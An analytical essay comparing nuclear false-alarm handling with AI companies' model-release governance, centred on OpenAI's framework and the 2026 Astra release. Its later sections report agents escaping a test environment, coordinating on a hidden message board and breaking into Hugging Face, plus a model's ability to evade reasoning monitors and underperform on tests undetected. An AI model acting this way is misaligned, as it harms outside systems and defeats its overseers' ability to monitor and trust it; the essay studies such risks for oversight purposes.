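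The repairs were sensible. NORAD got a display of its outgoing messages. This is much like sending a briefing's final wording back to the engineers who wrote the original report. NORAD also changed the line-check messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings, and the Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million. Strategic Air Command had previously told its duty officer to alert the crews on any sign of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first.

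### How close these alarms came

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. But GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". An opinion piece on the defence website Warrior Maven calls the near-miss claims greatly exaggerated, and points out that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

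The Senate report looks right on the narrow question, because many steps, all under senior control, lay between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. But Gates's memoir describes an alarm that came much nearer to the President than the formal counts suggest. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

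Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the date of the call is disputed. The National Security Archive's 2012 account puts it on 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019), in the Arms Control Association's version of the article that IPS ran, puts it on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of the call and roughly matches the numbers on the screens. If the 1980 date is right, the national security adviser was preparing to wake the President over data that Brown says the duty officers had doubted from the beginning, and the alarm evidently reached him before their doubts did.

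The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials learned too little because they blamed a chip and a mistaken test instead of their design of the system. He also thinks the same errors could have had worse consequences if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. This is hard to prove, but a short calculation supports the second point.

### What a second alarm adds

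The numbers in this example are invented for convenience. In any short period, the chance of an attack is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every thousand periods.

Over a billion such periods, the sensor would detect 990 of the 1,000 attacks and give about a million false alarms. Only about 0.1% of its alarms would therefore be for real attacks.

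If a second sensor were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, both sensors would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, and both would give a false alarm in the same period only about 1,000 times. When both gave an alarm, an attack would be under way about 50% of the time.

If one sensor raises an alarm and the other, working normally, does not, the chance of an attack drops to about one in 100,000. The duty officers followed roughly this reasoning in 1979 and 1980.

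The 50% figure depends heavily on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose that one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from a shared fault that triggers both. Joint false alarms then rise from about 1,000 to about 100,000, and two alarms together mean an attack only about 1% of the time. Even if the shared fault causes one false alarm in a hundred, two alarms together mean an attack only about 8% of the time. A second sensor, like a second reviewer, adds little when it can go wrong for the same reason as the first.

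By Smith's account, the November 1979 test sent simulated launch messages from both radars and satellites. Anyone who looked only at NORAD's display would have seen two kinds of sensor agreeing, when both sets of messages came from the same test. The officers avoided this mistake because they could also see data directly from the sensors.

The calculation also shows why political tension matters. If a crisis raises the prior chance of attack to one in a thousand, a single alarm from the same sensor has about a 50% chance of being real. An officer would then be much less inclined to dismiss the alarm, even though the sensor is no more accurate.

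### Petrov's five missiles

The best-known Soviet case came during such a period of tension. On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket plumes.

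His reasoning makes sense in terms of the calculation above. A malfunction could plausibly show five missiles, but a first strike was very unlikely to use so few, so the small number was evidence against an attack. It was not conclusive, because a planner who wanted only to disable the Soviet leadership might have used few missiles.

Most of what the public knows comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, and accounts such as IPS's repeat his version. No published Soviet log shows what he told his superiors or when. It is unclear what would have happened if he had passed the warning on as genuine. Other officers would have seen it, and they would probably have looked for confirmation from ground radars, which had detected no missiles. No one can therefore establish that he was "the man who saved the world", but he does seem to have made the right judgement with very little time and despite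 the system's warning.

### Categories in place of arguments

Thiokol's engineers had more than two hours to argue about the Shuttle's seals, though they lost the argument. A missile in flight leaves no time for that kind of discussion. Warning procedures therefore settle most questions in advance by defining what counts as confirmation, which data trigger which conference, and what each conference sets in motion. The people at the top of the chain receive little more than a confidence level.

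Dissent has to be immediate as well. An officer at one command post can say on the open line that the sensors show nothing, but cannot ask for a joint statement or appeal to the next level. The design partly compensates by giving several posts the same sensor data, so disagreement shows up without anyone needing the courage to object. The June alarm was dismissed largely because four groups compared their screens and found differences.

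Another good feature is that the early steps are easy to undo. Strategic Air Command's commander could start engines on doubtful evidence because the crews could shut them down again, while only the President could order an attack. On 14 March 1980 a Soviet training launch appeared to threaten Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began, and that the conference ended five minutes later, when the missiles turned out to be heading for Kamchatka in the Soviet Far East.

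These precautions carry some risk because the other side can see some of them. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to American aircraft preparing for war in a way that American officers would then see. A US defence official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

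Preset rules also work badly when events do not match them. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion at the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the June data were false, and wondered whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began during the confusion. Brown similarly worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one.

### Deciding before impact

All of this matters most if the President has to decide before anything has exploded. Under a posture called launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before the warheads arrive. "Launch under attack" sometimes means the same thing and sometimes means waiting for stronger confirmation.

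The military case for firing on warning is that land-based missiles sit in silos at known positions, so an attack could destroy many of them if the President waits. An enemy who expects the President to wait also has more reason to attack. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968, published in part by the National Security Archive (2019), called firing on warning the best military answer to submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The threat to the command network may matter more than the threat to the silos. Hart and Goldwater add that an attack could destroy much of the warning and command network in its first minutes, so a President who waits may find it harder to give any order at all.

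Critics reply that a false alarm is more likely than a real attack, and that launching in response to one would start the war the missiles exist to prevent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that false alarms are so dangerous because decision times are short. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, thought that building launch under attack into US war plans in the late 1970s had weakened older safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was really happening. Critics also point out that a surprise attack is unlikely to find the submarines at sea, so the United States could retaliate hours later without its silo-based missiles.

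The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether an order could still reach the submarines after a first strike. If it could, waiting would mean losing some missiles in a real attack but knowing almost for certain whether there was one. That seems a very good trade when the probability of an attack, given two agreeing sensors, might be 50% or 1% depending on an undiscovered fault. If it couldn't, an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by striking the command network, and the case for deciding early is much stronger. Improving the communications that survive an attack would help under either view.

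The Soviet Union tackled the same problem with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could launch a strike if it lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions. A few officers in a deep bunker would still have had to act. Leaders who trusted such a system would feel less pressure to fire on a warning, but they would be leaving the final decision to junior officers and a set of automatic conditions.

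US presidents have kept the option of launching nuclear weapons before an incoming attack lands, but they are not obliged to use it. Guidance published in 2013 told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce this option's role in planning while keeping the ability to launch this way.

### Human control when AI supports the warning

At the start of 2025, two texts set out US policy on AI in nuclear command. The Defense Department's October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, signed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the President's decision requires positive human action. In November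 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A new administration can replace a posture review without asking Congress, and Congress revises defence policy every year, so anyone who needs the exact rules for late 2026 should check for later texts.

Of the two American texts, only the review seems to cover warning. It applies to actions that *inform* the President, which should include judging whether an alarm is real. The act mentions weapon systems, the validation of orders and the execution of decisions, but not warning. An AI system that sorted sensor data and gave the duty officer a single confidence figure could probably satisfy the act easily, because people would still make the decision and carry it out.

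But officers could stop the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 only because they had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty computer. Having a person in the loop would not have been enough without that data. If an AI system combines the satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, it could introduce the kind of shared fault that turns 50% into 1%, and the officer would have no separate data to check it against. A stricter rule would require the raw displays to stay available on separate equipment and an officer to look at them before giving NORAD's assessment.

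Such a system would also be hard to train because no nuclear missile attack on the United States has ever taken place. All the examples of one would have to come from simulations, like the one that appeared on live warning screens in November 1979.

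## How AI companies decide to release a model

Several of the largest AI companies have written rules for deciding whether to release a model. These rules define capability thresholds and list the safeguards a model needs once it reaches each one. Officers who watch for nuclear attacks also follow rules that settle most questions in advance, because they have only minutes to decide, while AI companies usually have days or months before a release.

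OpenAI has published its release rules and several accounts of a difficult case, the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. They show fairly well how the company decides, but leave out some of the people who matter most to the decision.

### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High makes a known route to severe harm significantly easier, and needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical could open up a route with no precedent, so it needs safeguards during development.

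Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The 2023 version of the framework, quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, gave this work to a dedicated Preparedness team. If the model needs safeguards, staff also compile a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, which safeguards block each one, how well they work and how much risk remains. It should also mention any notable limitations of this information, including caveats like the valve engineers' about their single batch.

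Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory experiments or attacks by outside experts. It then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding safeguards.

| Who | Task | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who test the model | Write the two reports | None |
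| Safety Advisory Group | Judges the capability level and the safeguards | Advises |
| The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Accepts the residual risk | Decides |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and can demand information | Can delay a release |
| Full board | Oversees the company's leaders | Can reverse the decision |

OpenAI's review group must be confident in the safeguards before it recommends a release. The people who want to launch therefore bear the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers were used to. But the chief executive can reject the group's recommendation or decide without the group. OpenAI explains that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by never finishing its review.

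The chief executive also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles disagreements among them. NASA's technical authorities, by contrast, have reporting lines and funding outside the programmes they oversee. An adviser who relies on the authorising official for reappointment can still be honest, but has little protection if they keep recommending delays.

Under US military rules, more senior officials decide whether to accept higher risks. Under OpenAI's framework, the same person decides whether to accept the residual risk of High and Critical models, and may delegate either decision. A model's level determines which safeguards it needs and when.

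OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. An assessor who thinks to ask can therefore check what became of a finding, which would have helped in the valve example.

### How test scores become a category

The biology tests on Astra show how a threshold changes the evidence. OpenAI used four tests of whether the model could troubleshoot laboratory work, on the theory that novices struggle most with practical skills. It had set an "indicative threshold" for each test based on how well human experts do. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives the scores.

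| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Published protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

The middle columns differ because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biology questions. A model that refuses may still be able to answer, so the adjusted scores count refusals as successes to give a cautious upper estimate. Astra passes two of the four tests on the plain scores and three on the adjusted ones. OpenAI thinks two of those three may now be too easy to be informative and is considering retiring them.

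OpenAI concluded from this rather messy evidence that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, which seems sensible. But the "High" rating doesn't show that one test pointed the other way, that the treatment of refusals changed another result, or that two tests may soon stop being useful. A model that scored 32% on the virology test would also pass it.

For the Critical level, OpenAI replaced two older tests and used four that require a model to predict the results of biological experiments. Astra passed none of them. On one, it scored 0.40 and needed 0.60. OpenAI set the new thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that choosing them was difficult. An official who knows only that Astra is "below Critical" cannot tell that these thresholds are a rough first attempt.

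OpenAI staff treat test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. The group weighs all the evidence together instead of applying these thresholds mechanically, which can keep a flawed test from deciding the outcome. In one of the retired tests, for example, early versions of the model worked out part of the answer from a label that the test's designers had left in the software. This approach also means that the boundary depends on judgement, like the scores in a military risk matrix.

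A threshold is still useful because it forces a discussion that a long list of scores might not. Nobody has to decide each time whether a dangerous result deserves senior attention. But the official needs the scores as well as the category, particularly when the model is close to a boundary.

OpenAI also doesn't put a number on how much risk the category allows. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The rules for launching nuclear material, by contrast, allow at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of the highest radiation doses. One person at an AI company might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe harm and another only 1 in a million, yet both could sign the same statement. Nobody has a good way to estimate such probabilities for AI models. That is a fair reason to leave out a limit, but a weaker reason not to ask the authorising official for a rough estimate.

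### Astra reaches the Critical level

| Date in 2026 | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra |
| 7 August | It publishes this and pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | It announces further safeguards and a coming update to its framework |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had paused |
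| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |

The first step was fast. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evaluations had come in over the previous few days, and the company published its conclusion the day after reaching it. OpenAI promised tighter controls on Astra's network access, monitoring of everything the model did as an agent, and testing by government agencies.

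A model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Since Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

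These results do not quite prove that the definition is met, because it refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI erred on the side of caution by extrapolating from a few difficult targets to many.

This is the opposite of what one would expect from an adviser who wants less precaution. OpenAI had reasons to be careful, because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and it was under close scrutiny. A Critical label may also attract customers by signalling that the model is extremely capable. The usual incentive to rate risk low may therefore not apply when a company assesses capabilities, but it should be much stronger in the other half of the decision, when the company judges whether its own safeguards are good enough.

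That judgement came in the same announcement as the designation, two days before the release. Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate must have accepted the residual risk, but the two documents leave out who accepted it, what the group recommended and whether anyone disagreed. OpenAI may well have records of all this, since the framework requires it to document the group's decision and reasoning.

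### A rule with a blank in it

If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security standards that such models need. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI had not yet updated the April 2025 version when it designated Astra as Critical, as Not For Private Gain (2026) points out. This campaign, which opposed OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, accuses it of improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version and had meanwhile paused its largest planned training run of this kind.

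Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on two questions of interpretation. One is when the rule took effect. OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, by which time it had described safeguards in a blog post. If the rule took effect on that date, OpenAI specified the safeguards in time. But in other cases it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. If the same practice applied here, the instruction to halt took effect on 6 August.

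It is also unclear what counts as halting. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back certain larger runs for longer. This slowdown was real and probably expensive, but some development went on throughout. OpenAI could reply that work which met the new controls also met the standard, but nobody outside the company could check this because they hadn't seen a standard.

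The campaign's criticism therefore seems right about the order of events but less persuasive as an accusation of bad faith. Good security rules would have been hard to write in April 2025 for a model whose abilities nobody had yet seen. But a company that writes the standard while a finished model is waiting is under the pressure that a standard set in advance would remove. NASA was in a similar position when it judged the erosion of the Shuttle's seals by comparing it with earlier erosion. OpenAI could have compromised by having someone outside the company review the outline beforehand and leaving only the technical details for later.

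### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

A Safeguards Report resembles a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the Nimrod's manufacturer prepared for the Ministry of Defence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of safety cases for AI back to safety-critical industries.

OpenAI's framework lists claims that could support a release. The company can argue that malicious users won't succeed because the model won't help them, monitors will catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. It can also argue that the model won't cause harm itself because it lacks the ability to act alone, it has good values or follows instructions reliably, or oversight and restricted permissions would stop it. The argument must cover every plausible known route to severe harm.

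OpenAI combined several of these claims for Astra. The model refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring are meant to catch those the model doesn't refuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

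An illustrative calculation shows why one layer isn't enough. If each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts have a 59% chance of at least one success. If monitors independently catch 90% of the successes, the chance of an undetected success falls to about 8%. As with two reviewers or two warning sensors, this works only if the layers fail for different reasons. A disguise that gets past the model may also get past a similarly built monitor.

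The evidence about Astra's own behaviour looks stronger, but it is hard to interpret without the number of runs. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding systems in 56% of runs with its usual safeguards switched off, while Astra never tried. If Astra was run 100 times, for example, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

It is also unclear whether Astra would behave the same way outside the test. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to add that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The people who approved the release may have known this already, but readers of the first version had to infer it.

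Safety cases can also become routine. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those it has already tested. This saves a lot of work and is reasonable for a minor update. For a much more capable model, an old safeguard is a bit like an accepted risk on the Osprey, because the approval may still be valid after the situation has changed. The framework partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment when a change makes an existing report no longer reasonably applicable, but the company decides when that has happened.

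### Decisions before the release

Since training a model and using it internally can already expose outsiders to risk, those decisions need a justification too.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it, as well as why it is safe enough to deploy. A case for training has to work differently from one for release because the finished model doesn't exist yet and nobody can test it. The developer can test partly trained versions, or argue that the training environment would contain the model even if it turned out more dangerous than expected.

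OpenAI took the second approach with the large run it had paused. It set higher requirements for the security of the training environment and restarted the run once these were in place. The company has not published the argument, so it's unclear what result would have kept the run on hold.

With Astra, OpenAI made several changes to how it handled internal use. New versions had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests for unwanted behaviour, before staff could use them. Their use was then restricted for a period before they became more widely available as coding agents. Monitors watched all work in which the model used tools, and could call in people with the authority to stop it.

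These rules add a decision point that the release process lacked. But they came late for Astra, because OpenAI's staff were already using it when they concluded that it might be Critical. A company can measure a model's abilities only once it has at least part of the model, so it will always learn that it has crossed some thresholds only afterwards. Testing more often during training would shorten the delay. So would the stricter controls that the framework calls for on any model the developer expects to be near a threshold.

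### What outside testers could add

OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test Astra before the release. The system card summarises the institute's findings on whether people could monitor the model by reading its written reasoning. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that the institute estimated would take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could only solve ones that would take people under four minutes. Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

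The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not test whether Astra would use them to do so, and made no claim about how well people could monitor the model overall. Because time was limited, it could not complete the tests of the model working as an agent, which would have been the most relevant to that question. It also lacked many of the reasoning summaries it needed, including up to 80% of those from long simulated cyberattacks.

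This finding also affects the capability tests. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to do badly on a test, could sometimes do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI saw little sign that Astra would do this unprompted. Still, if a future model underperformed on purpose, the Capabilities Report could be wrong, and everyone who relied on it would make the same mistake. An outside tester using the same methods would probably make it too.

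SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had better access in some respects. It tested a version of Astra that OpenAI had trained not to refuse, and ran its capability tests with the production safeguards off. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on a virology test, about the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol on another, and a lower one on a third. Mixed results like these give an official some idea of how much the answer depends on who chose the tests.

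Neither organisation could stop the release. They had about as much formal power as the Safety Advisory Group, but less time. Under the framework, OpenAI commits to outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and when good testing is "available and feasible". This commitment would be firmer if testers were entitled to, say, three weeks with a nearly final model, because a company in a hurry would then have to give them access earlier instead of accepting an unfinished assessment.

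OpenAI published the limits of the institute's work alongside the results, which told readers much more than saying only that a government institute had tested the model.

### The committee that can say no

At OpenAI, only board members can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. In 2024 OpenAI announced that company leaders would brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were resolved. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

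The committee's formal position became stronger when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The company that sells the models is now a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation, and the committee is part of the foundation's board. Fortune (2025) reported that agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require safety decisions to come before financial considerations. The agreements also let Kolter attend the company's board meetings and see the information it gets about safety decisions. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee can require safeguards, including a halt to a release.

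Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, he said, it had held up a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the review chain can stop a launch, though Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, or why.

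The committee's weakness is probably its limited access to information. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff. If the company's leaders prepare the briefing, the committee hears about a decision mainly from the people who made it, much as NASA's Level I official heard that everyone below was satisfied. The committee can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for. The directors of the US nuclear weapons laboratories write assessments that reach the President unaltered. Applying a similar rule to the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation would take almost no effort, and it would let the committee see whenever the chief executive had overruled the group.

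Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they oversee decisions they may have supported as company directors. The agreements require one director besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board. On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making models behave as intended) from 2017 to 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's. If he is only an observer there, he appears to meet the requirement. He will also join the safety committee, where he can assess a Capabilities Report as a specialist.

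### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Several companies share the idea of fixed thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that three companies had set conditions for halting development or deployment if their safeguards fell short. All three said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

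The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a decision chain much like OpenAI's, and OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel Anthropic's. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together. High-risk cases also went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors. For models that might pursue goals of their own, Anthropic took on the burden of proof by promising an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

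Under Google DeepMind's framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan and sends it for approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The examples listed are two councils within Google DeepMind and one at Google. One hurried executive can't push through a council's approval as easily as a decision made by one person. But an outsider can't tell which of the three councils would decide in a given case, and after an accident it could be hard to find anyone who had accepted the risk.

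At all three companies, the people who judge a model's risk and the people who decide whether to release it work for the same employer. None of the three gives an outside reviewer the power to block a release.

### Why the companies keep so much discretion

OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it needs automated tests that keep up with its models, which it can now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Running slow expert studies for every minor update would occupy the people needed for the difficult cases. Fixed tests also stop being informative over time, as the biology tests did, and a company committed to them would be basing decisions on useless scores.

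The framework's provision for competitors is harder to defend on these grounds. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the release, judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, say so publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The rationale, which holds for some kinds of misuse, is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can get the same help from another. But the clause lets the least careful developer set the level that others need only exceed, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. *Path to Astra* does not invoke the clause.

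In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It is stricter in some ways, starting from a much lower level of harm: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI must record why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions this would no longer hold. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether to update its report. On that schedule, someone would have reviewed a nine-year-old risk acceptance for the Osprey about eighteen times.

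It also assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary and refers readers to the older framework for how the company decides whether to release a model.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. The new framework contains no instruction to halt development at the Critical level, although its top tier for cyberattacks has the same definition as that level. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and it says the company "may" consult outside experts, whereas the older framework described when the company would do so. OpenAI (2026) replies, in effect, that the comparison is mistaken, because the older framework "remains the foundation" and the new one applies only the parts relevant to the law.

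A company has good reason to promise less in a document that regulators can enforce than in one it wrote for itself. But this means OpenAI faces legal penalties for breaking its weaker promises, while the stronger ones, including the instruction to halt, depend mostly on its own leaders and the board's committee to enforce them.

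## When warnings did and did not reach the top of AI companies

OpenAI's release rules set out how findings should be passed from the staff who test a model to the chief executive. In August 2026 the company published an unusually detailed account of findings that were not passed far enough up. Agents running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face in July, and staff had seen signs of trouble since late May.

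Running the tests exposed outsiders to risk, so each decision to continue or restart them worked much like a launch decision, even though nobody was deciding whether to release a model at the time. The model that did most of the damage was for internal research, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

### The sightings before the Hugging Face attack

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident.

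| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No action on record |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
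| 5–6 July | After an internal service failed, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the holes they had found |
| 7 July | Nothing new on record | The hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Nothing on record while agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the same kind of test, then to evidence linking it to Hugging Face | They began stopping the tests within six hours of the alert, and told Hugging Face the next day |

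The responders who handled the June alert knew about the message board. But according to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The finding was lost between the responders and the leaders they worked for within nine days, and OpenAI has not explained how.

When the tests restarted on 7 July, those leaders knew about a break-in to one service, which staff had contained, repaired and reported to the supplier. On that information, restarting looks fairly reasonable. If they had also seen the May and June findings, they would have known that agents had been reaching the internet for weeks and passing each other information. Repairing one service might not stop that. Agents set up a new message board on 8 July. OpenAI's report doesn't name anyone who approved the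 restart.

The on-call advice in June is understandable, partly because the test measured hacking ability, so responders probably expected agents to scan the network around them. NASA's engineers similarly came to expect eroded seals. The way the behaviour was classified also mattered. OpenAI wrote afterwards that such behaviour does not always fit the usual classes of safety or security incident, and an event that fits no class may have no rule for who must be told. The readiness review for Columbia's last flight skipped the earlier foam loss for much the same reason.

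It is unclear exactly when OpenAI's leaders learned about the message board. The executive leadership received regular reports once staff had identified the scope of the incident, on 19 July at the earliest. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee appear in the account only after the attack, when they reviewed the repairs.

Several news reports were less precise about who knew. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI "knew as far back as late May" that its models were reaching the internet, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* put it much the same way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* stayed closer to the source, attributing the sighting to an internal team. A court may well treat a team's knowledge as its company's,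 but anyone trying to repair the chain has to separate the two, because the problem is that a team can know about a risk without the company's leaders knowing.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which was already under investigation and had outside lawyers helping with its response. OpenAI had little reason to invent its admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it had more reason to leave things out, and no outsider has filled in the gaps. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also studied the attack, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The May sighting, the June alert and most of the early July response fall outside those dates.

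### The emails to executives

Another warning did reach senior executives, months before the attack, when two OpenAI employees emailed them to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the emails and published the story in September 2026, and DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints it. By the employees' account, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and nobody added any safeguards.

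An executive who answers a concern with a deadline has heard it and decided against it, which is different from ignoring it, as the headline says OpenAI did. The evidence that the warning was given is strong, since reporters read the emails, but the claim that nothing changed comes from employees who declined to be named. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that the company takes any such concern seriously and has internal channels for raising it.

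On the public evidence, the executives heard about the employees' general worry about monitoring but not about the May sighting. A general worry is easy to weigh against a release date. The emails would have been much more persuasive alongside the sighting, because the internal team had seen agents on the internet without permission, which better monitoring is meant to catch.

Employees also told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, is not closely involved. If so, warnings of this kind mostly do not reach the person who normally accepts the residual risk of a release.

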